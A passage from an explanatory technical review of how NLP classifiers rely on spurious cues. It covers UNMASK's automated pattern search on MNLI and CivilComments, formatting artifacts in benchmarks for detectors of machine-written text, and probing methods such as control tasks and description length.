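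Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the signal. The first condition fails if, for example, a language model writes longer text whenever it makes a review negative. The second condition usually fails for probabilities close to 0 or 1, so logits are a safer choice.

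They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They selected film reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The classifier did not change, so its reliance on length should not have changed either. When they compared long reviews with short ones, the estimated effect of length grew as the correlation strengthened. With the double rewrite it stayed near zero throughout, while with the single rewrite it started near zero and drifted downwards.

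### UNMASK, from pattern to tested edit

All these experiments begin with a signal that someone has thought of. UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, also automates the search for signals. On MNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a sample of 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes a line of code for each that detects whether a pair has the pattern.
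2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code on the examples, and GPT-4o repairs it where necessary. Removing faulty rules and near-duplicates reduces 625 candidates to 172.
3. A statistical test looks for associations between patterns and labels in 70% of the sample, with a correction for the number of tests. Associations that pass must appear again in the other 30%. The program ranks the survivors by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.
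4. A screening step takes pairs that have the pattern but a different label from the one it predicts. It checks whether the classifier gives the predicted label more often there than on pairs without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being told what the label should be, and the program rejects the edit if the answer is wrong.

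Writing the patterns as code makes them exact. For instance, the negation pattern is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed words, such as "no", "never" or "didn't". But using code also limits what the search can find, since no simple rule can detect sarcasm or a shift of topic.

For each accepted edit, the last step measures

change = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one the pattern predicts. A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test, which compares the average change with its variation between pairs, gives a p-value below 0.01.

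The first three steps need no classifier and identify only which signals are available in the data. On RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, Ravuru and Srivastava found that refusing a request for personal information raised an answer's odds of being preferred 161-fold. They did not test whether any reward model uses this pattern.

All ten MNLI patterns passed the screening step for both BERT and RoBERTa. Screening compares different sentence pairs, so other properties of those pairs could have misled the classifiers. The table gives the results of the edits, with the number of edited pairs in the test under "Pairs".

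| Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Counts as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
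| "Never", "nothing" or similar in just one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
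| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

By this test, BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six. For the three patterns that only BERT uses, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points on the same edited pairs in each of three training runs.

The first section described the last pattern as one that neither model depended on, but the evidence on it is much weaker. Only 27 pairs were available, and BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than its drop for two of the patterns that count as used. The test's reported power is 0.34, so it would detect a true effect as large as the estimate only about a third of the time. It is safer to conclude that the test did not settle whether either model uses the pattern.

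### Cues that disappear together

The ten patterns overlap. Three measure shared words and six involve negative or absolute words, so one sentence pair often has several patterns at once. UNMASK normally removes them together and attributes the whole change to each one.

Ravuru and Srivastava show one such edit. The original premise mentions "all" the stupas and towers of certain styles in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that temples there can be pagodas "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o removed "all" from the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown. The edit removed four patterns at once, and the change in BERT's output counts towards all four.

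The new hypothesis still contains a negation, "cannot", but the code counts the negation as removed because the list of 21 words includes "can't" and not "cannot". The prompt prohibited GPT-4o from substituting unlisted synonyms, but keeping a pair contradictory often requires expressing the denial some other way. This edit therefore tests whether BERT relies on the listed negation words, not on negation in general. If BERT treated "cannot" much like "no", the test would underestimate its overall reliance on negation.

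Joint removal matters even more on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. UNMASK found ten patterns associated with toxicity, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, frequent use of "you", and insults such as "idiot". When it removed co-occurring patterns together, it counted all ten as used by both models. BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 24 points for interjections, 43 for religious words and 67 for insults.

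If many comments that mention a religion also contain an insult, much of the 43-point drop could come from removing the insult. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and treat the joint figure as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution. That limit holds only if the other removed patterns did not push the score the other way. They also ran a stricter test on CivilComments, in which the edit had to remove one pattern and preserve the others. For BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed this test, and interjections did not (p = 0.068). The stricter test is better evidence that BERT responds to mentions of identity groups themselves.

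### The sentiment words that seemed to do nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers trained on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb. The patterns it found were mostly lists of opinion words, such as "great", "lovely" and "interesting", or "stupid", "crap" and "terrible". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb appeared in enough texts to be tested, and none counted as used by the classifiers. Removing the words lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb. Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as correlations that the models have learned not to use.

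Other experiments show that such classifiers do use opinion words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, also trained on SST-2, on short sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary". BERT got none of them wrong and RoBERTa got 0.2% wrong, which they could not have done without using the only words that express an opinion. The results on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews also support this. BERT got 82% of these reviews right, but it would have got only 13% right if its answers had stayed the same after the edits.

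The contradiction disappears once the purpose of the edits is clear. UNMASK's edits have to keep the label, so a positive review must still be positive after "great" has gone. Either the rest of the review already conveys the praise, which is likely on IMDb with its average of 231 tokens, or GPT-4o has to put the praise another way. Take a classifier with this rule:

logit = −2 + 4 × ["great" or "wonderful"]

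Changing "A great film" to "A wonderful film" leaves a classifier's score at 0.88. The score would also stay the same for a classifier that ignored the adjective. Changing "great" to "dreadful" distinguishes the two classifiers, because the first one's score falls to 0.12 while the second one's stays the same.

The null result therefore supports the narrower claim that the classifiers do not depend on the listed words when the text expresses the same opinion in other ways. This is desirable in a sentiment classifier. Even this claim is based on one training run of one kind of model, and the human check of UNMASK's edits did not cover sentiment.

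Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the null result because opinion words are what a sentiment label measures. But insults are just as central to toxicity, and removing them had the largest effect of any pattern on CivilComments. The results probably differ because of what remained in the text after the edit. BERT may recognise praise in many forms but often miss hostility that contains no insulting words.

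### Rewrites that change the label or the style

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label (45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments). The MNLI failures were subtle. For example, replacing "never" with "rarely" can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

Even a small share of such errors can matter when the effects are small. If one edited pair in ten is no longer a contradiction, the average probability that even a perfect classifier assigns to contradiction will fall by up to 10 points. Half of the drops in the MNLI table are smaller than that. But all five failures were borderline, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that a more lenient reading would accept them.

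Changed labels should have affected RoBERTa at least as much as BERT, because RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI. But RoBERTa hardly reacted to the edits for the three patterns that only BERT uses, so changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's drops there. Changed labels may be part of the explanation where both models reacted. On CivilComments, one changed label in 50 is far too few to explain the drops.

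Removing shared words may also make the edited pair harder to classify. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The performer gave the magistrate money", but recognizing this takes a larger vocabulary. Some of the 15-point drop for shared words could come from the harder vocabulary. BERT's failures on HANS are additional evidence that it relies on shared words, because it answers "entailment" for pairs that share words but are not entailments, and harder vocabulary cannot explain those errors.

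Even careful human editors leave traces in the text they rewrite. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. A classifier under test could respond to the same traces. GPT-4o corrects spelling when it rewrites, and a rewriting model may also use certain words more often or make the tone more even. UNMASK compares each edited text only with its original, so it can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the intended edit.

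Retraining gives evidence that does not depend on the edited texts. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT so that relying on the patterns helped it less, and its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. A similar method reached about 60.5% in a single run using ten individual words chosen only for their association with the labels, so much of the gain did not require UNMASK's search.

On CivilComments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identity groups. They then retrained BERT's last layer on examples balanced with UNMASK's patterns. Accuracy in the worst of these 16 categories rose from 59% to 72%, close to the 70% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with groups labelled by hand. Balancing the IMDb data by its opinion words in the same way barely changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

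## What do detectors of machine-written text respond to?

Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Teachers use them to check essays, and conference organisers to check peer reviews. A false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating, so it matters whether a detector responds to how a text is written or to something incidental, such as where its lines break.

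Line breaks are convenient to study because an experimenter can change them without changing any words. The rewrites in the previous section often risked changing the meaning or vocabulary along with the signal. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) largely avoids that risk and traces formatting from the data to the detectors.

### Line breaks in the data

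Voznyuk and Grabovoy took ten sets of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from six published resources. Each set mixes human documents with ones that language models wrote from scratch. On each set, they trained a surface baseline, a logistic regression with 27 features that don't identify any words, such as sentence length, the share of digits and the rate of line breaks. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was between 0.833 and 0.997. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets 0.333 when both classes are equally common.

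Three of the sets consist of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Four formatting features nearly separated human from machine texts in these sets: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes. Their AUC was between 0.943 and 0.997. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance.

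The cause was the way people had assembled the data. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, close to the traditional limit of 80. The machine abstracts came straight from the models' APIs as solid blocks of text, with a median line of about 480 characters. In the set from SemEval-2024, a research competition, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine abstracts, so a program that only looked for double spaces would be 99% accurate. COLING-2025, a later competition that extended the same data, lacked this difference in spacing, but 91% of its human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine ones.

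Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalized the texts by giving them all single spaces, no line breaks, and plain quotation marks and dashes. The baseline's macro-F1 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv sets and by less than 0.03 on the other seven. Some of those seven are easy to classify for a different reason. In CHEAT, a collection of human and ChatGPT abstracts, the formatting features have an AUC of only 0.52, but a classifier based on word counts scores 0.99.

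Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) probably came across the same line breaks without looking for them. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, they trained detectors on linguistic features and used SHAP to see which ones mattered. On the COLING-2025 data, which also covers other kinds of text, the most important feature was "paragraph count", the number of non-empty stretches between line breaks. The texts that their detector correctly labelled human had a median of 17 "paragraphs" and 212 words. That is 12 or 13 words per paragraph, about as many as fit on an 80-character line, so the feature was probably counting wrapped lines. The detector labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in a test sample as machine-written, and the median paragraph count of those 2,753 was 1. Pudasaini and colleagues also conclude that the feature is a formatting artifact.

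### An edit that changes only the format

These results show that formatting is available as a signal. To find out whether detectors use it, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the formatting of machine-written documents. They call an edit admissible if it changes formatting or punctuation but never the words. A program can check this by deleting everything except letters and digits from both versions and confirming that the rest is identical. (The check alone would miss a deleted decimal point, but their edits change only spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes.)

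The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how the human and the machine documents in a set are formatted, including their line lengths and how often a double space follows a sentence.
2. Strip the formatting from a machine-written document.
3. Give one copy the human format and another copy the machine format.
4. Run the detector on the original and both copies.

The copy in the machine format is the placebo edit. It has been through the same process but has not moved towards the human class, so it measures general instability.

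The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) considers only the machine documents that the detector originally labelled correctly:

ARS = share labelled human after the edit to the human format

net ARS = ARS − share labelled human after the placebo edit

The net score can exaggerate reliance if a detector recognises few machine documents. Those few may be the ones whose formatting was most machine-like to begin with, so the human format changes them most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a measure that uses all the machine documents and the detector's score s, where a higher score means more machine-like:

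net shift = mean of [s(x) − s(x in human format)] − mean of [s(x) − s(x in machine format)]

The original score s(x) cancels out, leaving the average difference in score between the two reformatted copies. If a document scores 0.90 originally, 0.55 in the human format and 0.85 in the machine format, its net shift is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still labels all three versions as machine-written, so this document adds nothing to the ARS.

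### Results for three public detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three detectors that other groups had released, none of them trained on these benchmarks. One came with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT texts. OpenAI built another to recognise the output of GPT-2. The third is RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases text to evade detection. The table gives the net ARS in percentage points, followed by the net shift, for five of the ten sets.

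| Set | AUC of formatting | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 45.3 / +0.200 | 34.3 / +0.137 | 17.7 / −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.996 | 57.9 / +0.267 | 23.0 / +0.121 | 5.4 / −0.019 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 0.943 | 42.3 / +0.207 | 34.7 / +0.138 | 11.5 / +0.013 |
| IDMGSP | 0.785 | −33.9 / −0.171 | −0.5 / −0.005 | 3.5 / +0.046 |
| CHEAT | 0.519 | −1.6 / −0.010 | 0.4 / 0.000 | 0.0 / +0.001 |

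The HC3 detector initially recognised only 32 to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts. The human format reversed 42 to 58% of those correct decisions beyond the placebo and shifted the mean score by 0.20 to 0.27. The paper's abstract reports 20 to 27% as the share of reversed decisions, but its detailed results show that these figures are the score shifts.

On CHEAT, the human and machine documents are formatted alike, so the two edits do nearly the same thing. The net effect on the HC3 detector was indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the procedure doesn't produce an effect by itself.

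The result on IDMGSP, a collection of paper introductions, is stronger evidence because the format gap is reversed. Here, 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, the machine format should make a text look more human, and the net score should be negative. The score was negative, with the machine format reversing 41.8% of the correct decisions and the human format only 7.9%.

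A response to the line breaks themselves explains why the score was positive on arXiv but negative on IDMGSP, where the line breaks were in the other class. If the positive scores on arXiv had come from selecting documents the detector got right, or from a side effect of imposing the human format, the score should have been positive on IDMGSP too, because the selection and the procedure were the same.

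The reversal doesn't show why the detector responds this way. It may have learned from its training data that human-written texts contain line breaks, or wrapped text may be unfamiliar and lower its score. The effect is also one-sided, since no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions when Voznyuk and Grabovoy applied the machine format to human documents.

The evidence is less clear for the other two detectors. The GPT-2 detector responded to formatting on arXiv but showed almost no reversal on IDMGSP, so the control supports the finding for only one detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that RADAR does not rely on formatting at all. Its average score barely moved on arXiv, but the human format reversed 5 to 18% of its correct decisions there beyond the placebo. Selection may explain these reversals, or opposite effects on different documents may have cancelled out in the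 average.

Across the ten sets, the surface baseline's macro-F1 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's net ARS. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore recommend publishing a surface baseline with every benchmark, as a warning that takes little effort to produce. But part of the correlation is built into the method. The edits copy the formats found in each set, so they change a document a lot where the formats differ and hardly at all where they are alike. Net ARS could therefore vary between sets even if the detector's sensitivity to a given line break stayed the same.

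### Tokenizers that discard the signal

Some models can't use line breaks because their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, removes them. The tokenizer of DeBERTa, a model of the same general kind as BERT, collapses repeated spaces and discards line breaks, so an abstract produces the same tokens before and after normalization. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps both. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained the two models on the arXiv sets and got these macro-F1 scores:

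| arXiv set | Surface baseline | Baseline after normalization | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa scores about as well as the baseline with formatting, and DeBERTa about as well as the baseline without it. The data contains line breaks, but DeBERTa cannot encode them. A ranking on these benchmarks would make RoBERTa look far better at recognising machine-written prose, although most of its lead probably comes from encoding the line breaks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might have scored higher.

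### What happens on other benchmarks

RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on texts without the signal. After training on any of the arXiv sets, it had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on all four benchmarks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy count as free of the formatting artifact. It gave every document the same label, presumably "machine", because hardly any of them had wrapped lines. When they normalized the training texts first, the average rose to 0.652, a large improvement but still a modest score, since random guessing would get about 0.5. Normalization lowered macro-F1 by 0.225 on the arXiv sets themselves.

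Across all ten sets, the average score on other benchmarks rose only from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between a model's score on its own benchmark and its scores on the others narrowed from 0.320 to 0.216, but more than two thirds of the narrowing came from lower scores on the model's own benchmark. DeBERTa's scores hardly changed, as one would expect of a model whose input never included the line breaks.

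Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried giving less weight to training examples that were easy for the surface baseline. On the arXiv sets, the baseline's confidence was about 99% for nearly every example, so the reweighting left almost nothing to learn from. On SemEval-2024, both models gave every document the same label.

The surface baseline did not predict which sets would produce detectors that fail on other sets. With only ten sets, neither its correlation with the performance gap (−0.16) nor that of the formatting features alone (−0.24) was distinguishable from zero. The correlations were weak despite RoBERTa's collapse, probably because a detector trained on one arXiv set was also tested on the other two, where the same line breaks helped it. Detectors trained on the other sets can also fail for reasons unrelated to formatting.

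Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed repeated spaces, headings, bullet points and stock phrases such as "Certainly!" from the text before training detectors on it. The detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they had trained on, but those trained on abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers compared the loss of accuracy with changes in 80 linguistic features. For transfer between datasets, no single feature correlated significantly with the loss once they corrected for the number of tests.

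### Is a formatting habit evidence of authorship?

Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat formatting that comes from data collection as a spurious signal and differences in style as legitimate ones. The line breaks are easy to classify as spurious because they depend on how someone saved the file. If a person pastes an essay into a form as a single block, the missing line breaks are not evidence of who wrote it. Other formatting comes from the language model itself, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should use it.

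*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports many such signals in peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences. Every detector the researchers trained on these reviews was almost perfect, so they suspected a confound. They used sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations into many rarely active features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. The table shows some of the features with the largest effects on the detectors' output.

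| Feature, as described | Evidence for | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold section heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | a person | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| Closing parenthesis, then a full stop | a person | 45,779 | 30 |

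Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions like these are often too broad. The last feature, for example, probably responds to something narrower, since language models very likely ended a sentence with a parenthesis in more than 30 reviews. To check the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. The average effect on the detector's output agreed fairly well with the feature's importance score on the peer reviews (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81), but less well on the more varied COLING-2025 data (0.36 to 0.62).

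Dugan and colleagues note that earlier researchers recommended removing all formatting features. They disagree, because they see a good argument for using a formatting pattern that appears consistently in machine-written text across contexts. The peer reviews alone aren't enough to establish that consistency, because GPT-4o and Llama format even those reviews differently, and the double colons after headings may depend on the instructions the models received.

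The em dash is more likely to be a lasting habit of language models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that it is "markdown leaking into prose". Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type, is common in the texts that language models learn from. A model told to write ordinary prose will drop the headings and lists, but it can keep the em dash, which is normal punctuation. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which reports a rise in em dashes in medical preprints, points out that most keyboards have no key for the mark, while a model produces it as easily as any other. If the em dash is a lasting habit, Voznyuk and Grabovoy's normalization removes a real trait of some models along with the accidental line breaks.

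Signals from word choice are not necessarily more reliable. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts with the output of eight language models in five domains, using 14 features. Lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly a text uses its different words) were consistently informative, and both were higher in machine-written text. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of 14 comparisons, and entropy in 12. The usefulness of most other features depended on the domain or the model.

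Other studies differ on which features are stable, and even on whether a given feature is higher in human or machine text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites a test of 284 features on 27 models in which only measures of lexical density, the share of content words, were stable. In Pudasaini and colleagues' data, the ratio of different words to total words is higher for machine text in one benchmark (0.590 against 0.555), lower in another (0.608 against 0.626) and equal in a third. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) reports that many detectors associate greater diversity with human text, and that their verdicts can reverse when a model imitates an individual's style.

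Even a stable sign of machine writing may not reveal machine editing. When Shan and colleagues had models revise human texts, lexical diversity rose slightly but entropy fell. A classifier using the 14 features could tell human texts from fully generated ones with an AUC of 0.97, but from machine-edited ones with an AUC of only 0.80.

Shan and colleagues also caution that their results are associations. For Russian texts, Kirichenko gave the same models the same tasks in different wording. Rewording the tasks shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other, although a machine had written every text.

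Kirichenko also found that the software used to prepare a text can change the verdict. In one case, removing emphasis markers left the full text identical but changed which parts the software treated as headings. This turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human" for every model to which the test applied.

Dugan and colleagues propose letting whoever runs a detector inspect its features and decide case by case which ones to allow. For example, the double colon after a bold heading might be useful evidence to a conference that receives reviews in Markdown, if it does not depend on the instructions. It would not help a school that collects essays as plain text, because the essays would have no bold headings.

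## What does a probe on internal representations show?

To find out what a detector computes about a text before producing its output, researchers leave the text unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the detector's activations. Reformatting an abstract only shows whether line breaks change that output.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a complaint detector built on BERT encodes politeness. The experiment has five steps:

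1. Freeze the detector, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on several thousand messages and save the vector at one layer and one position in each.
3. Label every message as polite or impolite.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the vector.
5. Measure its accuracy on messages left out of step 4.

The probe computes

p(polite | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the saved vector and w contains one weight for each number in h. Training adjusts only w and b. In the first section, the complaint detector had an internal number that recorded capital letters. A probe for capitals would give that number a large weight and ignore the others.

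To probe for a property of one word, such as its part of speech, researchers normally use the vector at that word. For a property of the whole text, they average the vectors of all the tokens or use the one at the last token. The choice of position can change the result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes probes that predict how often a letter occurs in a word. Their accuracy was reliably above 80% at the word's own last token, but consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

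Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer and compare their accuracy. The best layer's score may then be partly luck, so it is safer to choose the layer on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another.

Researchers also choose the size of the probe. A logistic regression is a linear probe because its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the activations. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the prediction, so it can detect properties that depend on combinations of activations. But an MLP can also do more of the computation needed to predict a property, and much of the debate about probing is over how to distinguish what the probe computes from what the representations already encode.

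### High and low accuracy

If a probe's accuracy is high compared with a baseline, this kind of probe can read the property from these activations. A score of 87.8, the example in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers compare such scores with those from always guessing the majority class, from a probe on word vectors that ignore context, or from a probe on the same network with random weights. For an upper limit, they use human performance or a model trained directly on the property.

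A successful probe does not identify a unique direction in the activations that carries the property. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods found different directions that classified a language model's failures into three types almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against about 35% for a random control).

Low accuracy shows only that this probe, with this training data, did not detect the property at this layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, lists "not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy cannot support. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is less strict. It treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong evidence that the information is absent, though new evidence could overturn that conclusion.

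A probe's failure on one model is more informative when the same method works on another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports on linear probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, trained using 67 datasets and 25 models. The probes succeeded on 94.0% of the datasets for Qwen3-14B, but on only 13.4% for Pythia-14m, which is about a thousandth of the size. Faulty sentences or labels can't explain most of the failures on Pythia, because the same datasets worked for Qwen. Pythia could still encode grammaticality in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

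### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may succeed by memorising a label for each word. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify "the" from its vector only has to memorise that "the" is a determiner. It would score well even if the model had computed nothing about grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a network whose input layer represents each word separately and whose two later layers take account of context. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "the" might be tagged as a plural noun in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise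 each word and remember its tag.

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not consistently help, whereas reducing the number of hidden units did.

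A probe with low selectivity can still be useful. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word in a sentence governs another, an MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one. A simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, and they concluded that it could not extract some information about sentence structure.

Layers also compare differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy, the second layer seems to add almost nothing beyond what the untrained network provides. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe must get more of its accuracy from grammatical information.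 *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that word recognition also varies by layer in newer models, with the accuracy of probes for word identity falling, partly recovering and falling again over successive layers.

These figures also show a weakness of selectivity, which is that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe got 65% of the random tags right on ELMo's second layer and 76% on the untrained network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a related assumption, that a representation can't encode random labels. Its method, which prompts a language model for the property, scored 74.5% on random tags and so appeared to be the least selective in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite.

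Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, but it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. A sentence rarely occurs twice, so a probe couldn't reuse a random label it had memorised, and the control has to test for some other shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

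### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort by treating the labels as a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits for p = 0.95.

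Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the version called online coding, they both train it as the labels arrive. Alice sends a small first portion without a probe, they both train on it, and she uses the result to send the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next portion of labels | activations, probe trained on earlier portions)

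Here K is the number of possible labels and t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion.

Suppose a message encodes 1,000 yes-or-no labels, using 100 bits for the first 100. If the pattern is simple, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 from then on, so the other 900 labels would take 67 bits, for a total of 167. A probe that has to memorise might give the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and 0.95 for the last 500. The message would then take 432 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

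Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

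At the input layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. That layer has no context, so the probe can't distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, whereas each word's random tag is the same in every sentence. The random tags still take about 1.75 times as many bits to encode, so code length distinguishes the two tasks even at this layer.

Their other version, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. On the first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 units in the first and 35 in the second for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

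Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of the two contextual layers, but not their ranking by code length. Code length also distinguished the trained network from an untrained one more clearly. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the untrained one.

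A short code may be a clue that the model uses the property, but it does not prove it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to agree with the properties that were easier to extract by this measure.

### Can a representation hold more than the text?

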